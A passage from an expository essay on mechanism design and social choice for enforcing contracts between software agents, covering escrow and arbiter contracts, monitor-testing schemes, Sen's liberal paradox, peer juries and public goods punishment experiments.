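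Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's analysis seems to overlook one way of cheating, which is for the seller to send junk that nobody can decrypt. Junk carries no valid signature, so if the buyer complains, the contract cannot determine which party made it up and destroys both deposits and the payment. The buyer would therefore lose 20 by complaining but only 10 by accepting. It faced the same choice in the plain escrow, but Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari have it complain anyway. A designer could close the gap by making the seller deliver through the contract, which would then hold a record of what the seller sent. The simplified version in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) works this way.

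A matching hash also proves only that the buyer received the file it ordered. If the seller published the hash of a worthless file, the contract would still enforce payment for it. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari assume that the buyer already knows the right hash. They write that if delivery could not be verified, the problem would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, to solve without a trusted third party.

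### An arbiter for what a program cannot check

No program can inspect a roof repair or confirm that a book has arrived, so *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) brings in a third party, but only when there is a dispute. The buyer puts the price in escrow, and the contract pays the seller if the buyer accepts delivery. To dispute delivery, the buyer must add a wager. The seller can then give up, which returns the price and the wager to the buyer, or match the wager and send the case to an arbiter. The winner receives the price and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

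Let *x* be the price, λ the wager and γ the probability that the arbiter decides wrongly. An honest seller that matches the wager wins *x* with probability 1 − γ and loses λ with probability γ. For a dishonest seller the two probabilities are the other way round. The honest seller will fight and the dishonest one will give up if

*x*γ/(1 − γ) < λ < *x*(1 − γ)/γ.

With a price of 10 and an arbiter that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, any wager between 2.5 and 40 works. At a wager of 10, an honest seller who fights gains 6 on average, and a dishonest one loses 6. If the arbiter is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the wager must be between 6.7 and 15, and at 50 per cent no wager works. Schwartzbach shows that changing what winners receive and losers pay cannot remove this limit, because an arbiter no better than a coin toss gives honest and dishonest sellers the same chance of winning.

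If both parties behave as the theory predicts, nobody calls the arbiter. The buyer monitors delivery and decides whether to open a dispute, and the prospect of a reasonably accurate judgment keeps both sides honest. Under the contract, a party that fails to respond by a deadline loses the dispute, so a software agent that was offline when its response was due would lose.

The arbiter also protects against a form of blackmail. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that parties on a blockchain can use additional smart contracts to bind themselves in advance, which makes credible threats that would otherwise be empty. In the simplified hash contract, the seller can commit to sending a good file only if the buyer commits to rejecting it. With a deposit of 3, a buyer that gives in gets 14 − 10 − 3 = 1, compared with 0 if there is no sale. The seller earns no more than it would from an honest sale,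 so the attack appeals only to a seller that would rather see the buyer worse off. With a deposit above 4, the buyer would refuse the sale. But in Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's full version, the seller can threaten to send junk, and no deposit is large enough to prevent the attack. Schwartzbach's contract resists it because a seller that forces the buyer to make a false complaint risks having the arbiter uphold that complaint.

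### A challenge that exposes a false report

Some obligations depend on facts that both parties can observe but no third party can verify. Suppose the buyer has inspected a dataset on the seller's server and has promised to pay what it is worth, which is 14 if the quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer then has a reason to claim that the quality is low.

The economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo published a solution in 1988. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain it with an example that has these two values:

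1. The buyer reports the value. If it reports 14, it pays 14 and the sale is complete.
2. If it reports 10, the seller can accept the report, and the buyer pays 10. Otherwise the seller challenges.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and then has the chance to buy the dataset for 6.
   - If the buyer takes this offer, the seller receives the 6 and the buyer's fine.
   - If the buyer refuses, the seller pays the third party 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the dataset.

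The offer at 6 tests how much the buyer values the dataset. A buyer that values it at 14 does better to accept, because it gains 8 from the offer and can expect only 7 from the coin toss. A buyer that values it at 10 does better to refuse, because it gains 4 from the offer and can expect 5 from the coin toss. The fine doesn't affect this choice because the buyer has already paid it. The table gives the resulting payoffs, with the seller's first, excluding the cost of supply. They are calculated on the assumption that a seller that wins the coin toss values the dataset as much as the buyer does.

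| | True value 14 | True value 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 14 | 14, 0 | 14, −4 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller accepts | 10, 4 | 10, 0 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller challenges | 15, −1 | −4, −4 |

The seller gains by challenging a false report of 10 and loses by challenging a true one, so a buyer that expects this tells the truth. The seller, as counterparty, monitors the buyer's report and starts enforcement, and the buyer's response to the offer replaces a judgment. The third party only has to collect fines and keep track of the moves, so it doesn't need to know anything about datasets.

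A price that depends on quality requires a sequence of moves like this one. Maskin proved that a mechanism can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. If a monotonic rule selects an outcome in one situation, and that outcome does not fall in anyone's ranking in another, the rule must select it there too. A sale at 10 is the right outcome when quality is low. It does not fall in either party's ranking when quality is high, so a monotonic rule would set the price at 10 in both cases. Moore and Repullo could implement non-monotonic rules because they used subgame-perfect equilibrium instead.

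Their scheme depends on common knowledge of the quality, meaning that each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues replace this assumption with signals that are nearly always correct. In a numerical version of their first example, high and low quality are equally likely, and the buyer's and seller's signals conflict 1 per cent of the time. When they conflict, the buyer's signal is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Suppose the seller's signal indicates high quality and the buyer reports 10. A seller that believes the buyer is honest will conclude that its own signal was wrong and will not challenge the report. A buyer that foresees this will report 10 for a high-quality dataset as well. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, and with this pattern of signals no equilibrium comes close to it, even as errors become vanishingly rare.

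A different pattern of errors allows an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports 10 and the seller never challenges. The buyer would take a challenge as a sign that the quality was low after all, so it would refuse the offer at 6 and the seller would have to pay the fine. Aghion and colleagues prove that for any mechanism that uses a sequence of moves to implement a non-monotonic rule, some arbitrarily small disturbance to the players' information creates a bad equilibrium.

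In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a Bank of England working paper, Eccles and Wegner (2016) question whether such disturbances are realistic, arguing that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. If the players are certain of their own preferences, mechanisms in which one player moves and the other responds are always robust. In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or refuses it. Workers who know the value of their alternatives learn nothing from the offer, so a firm that is almost sure which kind of worker it faces will nearly always offer the appropriate wage.

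Mechanisms with more than two stages often remain fragile even under this assumption. Moore and Repullo's scheme has three stages, and the seller will doubt its own signal even if the buyer is certain what the dataset is worth. Regardless of how people behave in laboratory tests of the scheme, this is a concern for software agents that measure quality with different programs, because their results will sometimes differ.

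### Tokens for catching violations

Some breaches have no single victim to challenge them. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a website where agents post content that must not be abusive or infringe copyright. Checking every post centrally may cost too much, and fines are useless against agents that can leave and return under a new name. The agents therefore check one another's posts. Each post costs its author one token. When a monitor finds a violation, it earns tokens and the site discards the post.

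Suppose violations are accidents and each post is bad with probability *b*. A monitor earns 1/*b* tokens for each violation it finds (five tokens if *b* is 0.2), or one token per check on average. Agents with plenty of tokens would not volunteer to monitor and agents with none could not post, so the number of tokens in circulation has to stay constant. Each posting fee therefore goes to another agent at random, and a randomly selected agent with enough tokens pays each reward. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and returning under another name.

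In a large population of patient agents, an agent can gain almost nothing by departing from the simple rule of volunteering to monitor whenever it holds fewer than a certain number of tokens. If all agents follow this rule, monitors catch every violation. Alechina and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with an average of two tokens each and a volunteering threshold of five. Even from an extreme starting distribution, the distribution of tokens came close to the predicted one after about five rounds per agent.

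Deliberate violations change the result. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is impossible when an acceptable post is worth 1 to its author and a bad post that gets through is worth κ > 1. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would attempt one. Monitors that earn tokens only by finding violations would then have no reason to look, so they would save the effort and report that there were none. But if nobody looks, authors gain by violating the norm.

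The system can still make violations arbitrarily rare by ordering checks at random after posts arrive. If it orders a check on each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, a violation gets through with probability 1/κ, so its expected value is κ × 1/κ = 1, the same as that of an acceptable post. When κ is 1.25, this means checking a fifth of all posts.

Authors are then indifferent between good and bad posts, so the system has to steer them towards a low target rate of violations, β*. Monitors receive 1/β* tokens for each violation they find. The system orders checks with probability 1 − β*/(βκ), where β is the violation rate observed so far. For a target of 1 per cent and κ of 1.25, this probability is 0.2 when violations are on target and 0.6 when they are twice as common. If violations fall below target, checks become less frequent and violating becomes worthwhile again. The system has to allow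 some violations because the monitors would otherwise have no income.

Random selection also limits collusion. Two agents might agree to submit bad posts for each other to find, but the system will rarely choose the accomplice as monitor. A colluding group is also as likely to pay a reward as to receive one. The model is less useful for working out how to judge violations. It assumes that anyone can check a monitor's evidence in negligible time, so the agents never dispute whether a post broke the norm.

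### Secret instructions that test the monitor

A monitor that reports no problem may have checked carefully or not at all. Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) illustrates this with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, he will report one without counting. Rahman suggests that Ann should secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob then has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

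The same method works when a monitor watches another worker. In Rahman's main example, an owner employs Friday to work and Robinson to watch him, and effort costs each of them 1. The owner privately tells Friday either to work, with probability μ, or to shirk, and Robinson does not learn which. Robinson is paid only if his report of what Friday did matches the instruction. He earns 1/μ for a matching report if the instruction was to work, and 1/(1 − μ) if it was to shirk.

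With μ at 0.9, the two payments are about 1.11 and 10. If Robinson watches and reports truthfully, he can expect 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, or 1 after subtracting the cost of his effort. If he rests, he can also expect 1, whether he always reports work (0.9 × 1.11) or always reports shirking (0.1 × 10). He is therefore just willing to watch, and slightly higher payments would make him prefer it. Robinson doesn't need to watch all the time. If he watches a random quarter of the time, the owner can pay Friday 4 whenever Robinson confirms that Friday followed an instruction to work. This averages 1, enough to cover Friday's effort.

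The owner loses a tenth of Friday's work to the test. Rarer tests waste less work but need larger payments. When μ is 0.99, the owner must pay Robinson 100 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked. The owner can avoid the waste by asking Friday for a harmless deviation instead, such as Rahman's suggestion of changing the colour of his socks. America's airport security agency already uses a similar method, superimposing images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens. An agent marketplace could likewise plant defective datasets and pay its inspectors for identifying them.

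Neither Robinson nor Friday could run this scheme in the owner's place. If Robinson were in charge, he would have to pay Friday himself after the work was done, so he would never confirm it. If Friday were in charge, he could tell himself to work and then shirk, so Robinson's truthful report would not match the instruction and would earn nothing. Rahman assumes that the two will not meet again, so his conclusion is that a one-off deal needs a third party to keep the secret and pay the wages.

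The scheme's main weakness is that it depends on secrecy. If Friday reveals his instruction, Robinson can collect his payment without watching. Strulovici (2021) points out in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that the principal and the monitored agent could also make a corrupt deal.

Strulovici asks whether further monitors could solve the problem by checking the ones before them. Suppose a monitor discovers an offence that carries a fine of 10. The offender would pay up to 10 to keep it quiet, so the monitor's reward for reporting it must be at least 10. But that reward also gives the monitor a reason to invent offences. If the next monitor always investigates and detects half of all false accusations, the fine for making one must be at least 20. That monitor then needs a reward of at least 20 to refuse a bribe, so the fine for its own false accusations must be at least 40,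 and so on. Strulovici proves that if investigations can fail and rewards have an upper limit, a chain of monitors cannot both prevent such bribes and investigate truthfully. He takes this as a sign that institutions depend on enforcers with ethical motives.

### What each mechanism needs

The mechanisms assign monitoring and judging to different parties, and each needs something that may be missing in practice.

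| Mechanism | Who monitors | What decides the case | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain escrow | Buyer | Buyer's confirmation | Spare funds and a buyer willing to lose its deposit |
| Deposits with a hash check | Buyer | A computation | Spare funds and a file whose correct hash the buyer knows |
| Wager before an arbiter | Buyer | Arbiter | Spare funds and an arbiter that is right more than half the time |
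| Challenge and test offer | Seller | Buyer's response to the offer | A third party to collect fines, and common knowledge of the facts |
| Tokens for violations | Other agents | Evidence that anyone can check | Cheap proof and a continuing supply of violations |
| Secret instructions | Paid monitor | Comparison with the instruction | A trusted party that keeps secrets, and no collusion |

Of the deposit schemes, only plain escrow fails outright, because payment depends on the buyer's word alone. The hash check and the arbiter both let the buyer start a dispute but not control its outcome. The better choice for the dataset trade depends on the likely breach. A hash can show whether the seller sent the file the buyer ordered, and payment channels, which let two parties settle many transfers outside a blockchain, rely on similarly checkable records. If the parties are more likely to argue about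 the data's quality, they will need an arbiter. Both schemes exclude agents without spare credits, and raising the deposits to deter more determined cheats will exclude more agents.

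## Social choice: who may enforce, and who decides what counts as a breach

A deposit or an arbiter binds only the parties that have agreed to it, and mechanism designers usually see nothing wrong with such an agreement if both sides want it. Social choice theorists have questioned this view since 1970, in a long debate over an example with two people and one book. Both people would gain from making a deal, but each would then want to break it, and an outsider could hardly enforce it without intruding on their private lives.

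### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined a prude and a libertine with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Later writers call them Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would sooner read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but the thought of Prude having to read it would please him more.

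| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

If Prude and Lewd each control their own reading, Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does. But both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd, so the outcome violates the Pareto principle, by which society should prefer one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Sen proved that no social decision rule that works for all possible preferences can respect both this principle and even a minimal right to control one's own affairs.

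The obvious remedy is an exchange in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. The economist Ben Fine noticed in 1975 that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the men can pass the copy between them, there is a fourth outcome, in which both read it. If each man lowers his own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3 when he keeps his promise, the payoffs match those of the dataset trade and fit both men's rankings. The table lists Prude's payoff first.

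| | Lewd abstains | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Prude does not read | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Lewd does, Prude gains 1 by leaving the book closed. Lewd likewise gains 1 by reading it, whatever Prude does.

### Trading a right away

In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim*, Allan Gibbard (1974) proposed that people can waive such rights. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd uses his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Under Gibbard's rule, Prude's right is therefore waived, and Prude reads the book.

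Gibbard's rule uses the two rankings to determine what Prude would waive, but it doesn't make him read. Voluntary cooperation doesn't always produce a stable deal either. Breyer and Gardner (1980), in *Liberal paradox, game equilibrium, and Gibbard optimum*, found that the core may be empty, meaning that for any outcome people settle on, some person or group could do better by breaking away. The two readers don't have that problem, because neither can secure more than 0 alone, but they still need a reason to keep their promises.

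Sen (1983) objected in *Liberty and Social Choice* that enforcing the contract would invade the private sphere the rights exist to protect. He pictured a policeman visiting Prude to check that he was reading. Critics have attacked most of the assumptions behind this objection.

One assumption is that the contract needs a policeman. In a chapter of *Justice and Its Surroundings* written with the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt, de Jasay accepts that a contract that nobody has yet performed is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the parties can choose terms that reduce the risk of default. If both perform at the same time, each on condition that the other does, the contract is self-enforcing. Reputation and informal sanctions also help, and the gains from the contract can pay for private insurance or enforcement. Prude might read a chapter a week and stop if Lewd opened the book, which would turn the deal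 into the repeated trade described earlier. All this assumes that each party can find out what the other has done.

De Jasay and Kliemt agree with Sen about the facts on that point but draw a different conclusion. They argue that nobody would give anything in return for a promise to read behind a closed door, since he could never tell whether the other man had kept it, so there would be no contract to enforce. This seems too quick. Prude could answer Lewd's questions about the plot, which would be decent evidence that he had read the book, without anyone entering his study. Lewd's promise not to read it is much harder to check, because nothing he could show Prude would prove that he had never opened another copy. Likewise, in the dataset trade, a seller can produce evidence that it delivered, but a buyer that has promised not to pass the data on cannot easily prove that it hasn't.

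Whether an inspection violates Prude's right may depend on whether he agreed to it when he signed. De Jasay and Kliemt think it is odd to protect people's freedom to decide by banning them from trading liberties away. Employees give up the liberty to work for someone else, and few people consider that illiberal. But De Jasay and Kliemt allow that a society might make some liberties inalienable for the sake of third parties. For example, someone who never speaks in public may benefit from other people's free speech, and so has an interest in their not selling it.

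The strongest point on Sen's side is that Prude may have changed his mind by the time the policeman arrives. Letting Prude pay damages instead of reading would weaken this objection but not remove it. Courts in common-law countries take a similar approach to employees, rarely ordering them back to work and usually awarding damages instead. A contributor to Crooked Timber's blog discussion *Lewd and Prude* (2009) replied, in effect, that the state would still be using coercion, since it would punish anyone who refused to pay. A deposit paid in advance would avoid the need to force payment, but someone must still decide who forfeits it.

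Sen also suggested that the two might not want the contract, because they value their liberty more than what they would gain by selling it. That may well be true of many people, but if they make no contract, neither owes the other anything. His objection is most persuasive against outsiders who monitor private conduct. It is weaker against a contract under which the debtor supplies the evidence and the creditor checks it, which is a reason to have the counterparty do the monitoring where the evidence allows.

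### Rights as permitted moves

Sen defined a right by its outcomes. If two outcomes differ only in a person's private affairs, society must not choose the one that the person likes less. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) produced a counterexample, which Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, set out in detail. Two men each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants their shirts to match, preferably in white. The second wants them to differ, preferably with himself in blue. Neither knows what the other wants, so each avoids the shirt that could lead to his own worst outcome:

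- The first man's worst outcome is to wear blue while the other wears white, so he picks white.
- The second man's worst outcome is for both to wear blue, so he picks white too.

Suppose two men each choose what to wear, and both turn up in white. Given the first man's choice, the second would rather have worn blue. If the second man's right covers the choice between these two outcomes, Sen's definition implies that someone has violated it, although both men dressed as they chose. Sugden (1985) also argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that Sen's 1983 defence of his theorem failed.

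Gaertner and colleagues therefore describe rights using a game form, which lists the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, but leaves out the players' preferences. They represent rights by dividing the moves into permissible and impermissible ones. Sen's conflict remains, since Prude and Lewd still end up with 0 each when both make permitted moves. But a judge should now look at whether the moves were permissible, because an unwelcome outcome is not in itself a breach. If the seller promised to send a file and sent it, the buyer's empty archive shows only that something went wrong. If the seller promised that the buyer would end up with a usable dataset, the outcome does matter, so the parties should specify which they mean.

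In a game form, the right to enforce an obligation is a further set of moves. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of a loan that the debtor must repay if the creditor demands it after a certain date. Until the creditor asks, the debtor may keep the money. For the dataset trade, the moves might be these:

1. The seller delivers the dataset or defaults.
2. After a default, the buyer may demand delivery, suspend its payments or let the matter drop. It may not suspend payments if the seller has delivered.
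3. If the buyer demands delivery, the seller must deliver. Refusing is a second breach.

The buyer is not obliged to choose any particular move at the second step. De Jasay and Kliemt make this point by citing the legal theorist Alf Ross, who remarked that a rule giving someone a power does not oblige them to use it.

Pattanaik and Xu identify a weakness in this approach. An employer may dismiss an employee, but not for the employee's religion. The permitted and forbidden dismissals are the same move made for different reasons, so a game form, which represents only moves, cannot distinguish them. Counterparty enforcement has the same problem. A marketplace might want to let a seller stop dealing with a buyer at any time, except in response to a complaint from the buyer. Someone then has to establish why the seller left, which is harder than establishing that it left.

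### What a duty to enforce takes away

If the buyer has a duty to sanction breaches, rather than permission, it can't let the matter drop. Suppose the dataset arrives a day late, which lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.2 and raises the seller's by 0.3. The prescribed sanction is a week without trade, which lowers each party's payoff by 2. With permission only, the buyer can accept 0.5 in compensation instead. Compared with punctual delivery, the buyer is then 0.3 better off and the seller 0.2 worse off, so the seller has no reason to be late again. A duty would force the buyer to impose the sanction, and both would lose 2.

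Freedom to settle can also encourage breaches, because a seller that can always buy a waiver for less than its breach saved will breach whenever it likes. A large seller may even get waivers for nothing by threatening to drop small buyers that complain. A duty to enforce protects those buyers, because they can truthfully say they have no choice. It also protects third parties whom a private settlement would ignore. If the late file contained a safety warning that other agents were waiting for, the buyer should not be able to sell its silence. A permission to enforce therefore suits breaches that hurt only the counterparty, if the counterparty is strong enough to insist. For other breaches, somebody else should probably have the duty, because giving it to a weak victim does not make the victim stronger.

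Where these permissions come from also matters. *Individual Rights and Legal Validity* (1996) examines how rights come into existence and argues that analysing them requires looking at the whole legal system. A buyer's right to suspend payment gives little protection if another rule lets the seller rewrite the contract.

### Moves outside the rules

A mechanism has to deter the moves it forbids, because forbidding them doesn't stop anyone from making them. In what Hurwicz called the true game, the seller can refuse a valid demand, the buyer can suspend payment for no reason, and the arbitrator can take a bribe.

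Deterring the arbitrator again raises the question of who guards the guardians. A finite chain of guardians either ends with one whom nobody guards or loops back to an earlier one. Hurwicz's automatic devices and his intervenors could each end a chain of the first kind. The hash check in a smart contract is an automatic device of this sort, as long as no one can alter the program. Paid monitors only lengthen the chain, unless something else keeps them honest.

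In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, producers withdraw their work if the enforcer neglects its duty, so enforcement forms a loop. The shortest possible loop is two agents that enforce each other's obligations. It needs no outsiders, and because the agent enforcing an obligation is also the only victim of a breach, any bribe to ignore the breach would compensate the victim. But this also makes the enforcing agent an interested party in every dispute, and if the two disagree about what happened, nobody in the loop can settle it. A longer loop can include a disinterested judge, but it also gives its members more chances to collude against someone outside it.

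### A shared list of wrongs

When many agents enforce, they can fail simply because they disagree about what deserves a sanction. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's *What Is Law?* (2012) models this problem in a setting where all punishment is decentralised. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, and only a boycott by both deters it from cheating. Each buyer has its own private standard for whether the seller has done wrong, and neither can be sure how the other would classify a given act.

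Suppose that the seller gains 1 from a breach and loses 0.7 for each buyer that joins a boycott. If only the victim boycotts, the seller still gains 0.3, so the second buyer has to join at least 43 per cent of the time (0.3/0.7) to cancel the expected gain. The second buyer probably will join if the seller delivered an empty archive. If a dataset is missing a twentieth of its rows, however, one buyer may see a breach and the other an ordinary imperfection. The victim then boycotts alone, which harms it and has too little effect to deter the seller. A victim that expects this may not boycott at all.

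Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not, but leaves punishment to the buyers. Each buyer can use the classification to predict when the other is likely to boycott, which is enough to make joining worthwhile. A buyer that suffered no harm joins because the arrangement also protects it, and would collapse if it stayed away. This works only if the public classification is reasonably close to each buyer's own view, because a buyer whose complaints are never recognised gets nothing in return for supporting the other buyer's boycotts.

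Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that people commonly associate with law from these incentives. The classification should be public and stable so that buyers can predict one another. It should be general enough to cover new cases, and open to the buyers' evidence and arguments, or they will doubt that it will protect them. It should also have only one authoritative version, since two conflicting classifications would bring back the original problem. A group could choose its classification by vote, much as groups in some laboratory experiments have voted on their sanctions.

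The model suggests that the operator of an agent marketplace could intervene with fairly little effort, by publishing only a precise definition of breach and leaving every sanction to the buyers. The definition would include how late is too late and how many missing rows are too many. The model is less useful when the buyers agree on the definition but disagree about the facts.

### Juries of peers

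One way to settle the facts is to let several peers vote. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently, a majority is more reliable than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. Take jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

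0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Three jurors are therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, and five are right 83.7 per cent of the time. If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a jury of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

With jurors who are right 70 per cent of the time, a larger jury also allows a milder sanction. If every delivery in the dataset trade goes to judgment, the earlier condition that (*p* − *q*)*s* must exceed 1 requires a sanction above 2.5 with one juror, 1.8 with three and 1.5 with five.

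Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Jurors may copy the most confident juror, or all rely on the same incorrect server log. The table compares independent jurors with two kinds of dependence. In the middle column, all jurors copy one juror in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest. In the last column, misleading evidence makes every juror wrong in a fifth of cases, and each juror is right 87.5 per cent of the time in the others. In every column, a single juror is right 70 per cent of the time overall.

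| Jurors | Independent | Same opinion in half of cases | Misleading evidence in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 85% | 80% |

With either kind of dependence, extra jurors soon add very little. Five software agents that run the same evaluation program on the same log are no more informative than one. A marketplace would gain more from a second source of evidence, or from jurors built in different ways, than from more jurors of the same kind.

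The voting rule also affects how often the jury errs. If three independent jurors must be unanimous to convict, the chance of convicting a seller that performed drops from 21.6 per cent to 2.7 per cent. But the jury then convicts only 34.3 per cent of sellers that defaulted, and the sanction has to exceed 3.2 to deter default. Unanimity may still be the better rule where a wrongful conviction would ruin a seller's reputation.

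If the buyer sits on the jury with two independent peers and always votes to convict, only one more vote is needed for a conviction. The jury then convicts 91 per cent of sellers that defaulted and 51 per cent of those that performed. The difference is 40 percentage points, the same as for one neutral juror alone (70 per cent against 30), so the buyer's vote cancels the benefit of the second peer. If the seller also has a seat and always votes to acquit, the two parties' votes offset each other, and a jury of three is no better than its one neutral member.

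## Laboratory experiments with people

A self-interested buyer that has paid for an empty archive will not spend more credits to hurt a seller it will never meet again, so in theory its threat to do so is not credible. Experimenters have tested this prediction by paying people according to how they play and letting them pay to destroy one another's earnings. People punish far more than they would if they were purely self-interested, and potential cheats respond to the threat. Whether anyone gains depends on how long the players stay together, whom they punish, and whether those punished can retaliate.

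### The public goods game

Most of this evidence comes from the public goods game, a Prisoner's Dilemma for more than two players. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter 1999), each of four people receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each member. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each token, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If everybody contributes everything, each member earns 32. If one member keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

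In the rounds with punishment, members then saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and later points cost more, for a total of 30 tokens for all ten. A group could therefore deter free riding cheaply. A free rider who had earned 44 tokens lost 4.4 per point, so if the other three members assigned one point each, the free rider ended up with 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing.

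A free rider harms the other three members of the group, so punishment by them is counterparty enforcement. None of the three has a selfish reason to punish in the last round, or in any round if the group is about to break up. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while a computer reshuffled the others every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

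| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Participants punished roughly in proportion to the offence. In fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, about twice what deterrence required in the example above. When members of fixed groups received points for contributing less than all their tokens, they contributed more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases.

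Participants in the reshuffled groups could meet again, so some might have hoped to benefit from a free rider's improvement. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions in which nobody met the same person twice, and the results hardly changed. They used the same rule with 240 students in an experiment published in 2002, in which each token spent on punishment took three from the target. As Sigmund (2007) points out, punishers in that design knew that only other people would benefit from a free rider's later contributions.

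Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. The median rating of their anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Anger can make a threat of punishment credible when self-interest would not, because a potential free rider has to consider that victims may punish even at a loss to themselves. A designer of software agents cannot assume that the agents will have any equivalent of anger.

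### Higher contributions and lower earnings

Punishment costs the punisher money as well as the target, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than groups without it. Groups with punishment were earning more than those without it by the fourth round if their membership was fixed, and by the ninth if it was reshuffled. By the tenth, punishment raised earnings by about 20 per cent in fixed groups and 10 per cent in reshuffled ones.

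In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested whether punishment would be more beneficial in a longer game. They put 207 people into fixed groups of three for either ten or fifty rounds (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). Each token contributed to the group project paid 0.5 to every member, and members could give up one token to take three from someone else. In the ten-round game, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens per round but lowered earnings by 4.7. In the fifty-round game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens, and by the end the groups that could punish were earning about 3 more per round than groups that could not.

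The savings came mostly from punishing less. People who knew they had fifty rounds ahead contributed more and punished more mildly, even in the first ten. Gächter told Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, that free riders in a long game know others will punish them, so punishment is rarely needed. Earnings collapsed in the fiftieth round, when some players risked free riding and others punished without fear of consequences. Costly punishment therefore looks unprofitable for parties that will deal with each other only a few times, even though it changes their behaviour.

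Punishment also has to be cheap for the punisher to sustain cooperation. In *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, Egas and Riedl tested groups of three whose members were not all students. Each punishment point cost the punisher one or three units and took one or three from the target. Cooperation broke down when punishment was relatively expensive or had little impact. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a group with an ineffective appointed enforcer can do worse than a group with none. Many experimenters have let punishers spend one unit to take away three, and their results may not carry over to a setting where punishing a cheat costs the punisher as much as the cheat loses.

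### Punishing the people who contribute

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point cost one token and took three from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it. The table gives average contributions, again out of 20, for half of the cities.

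| City | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

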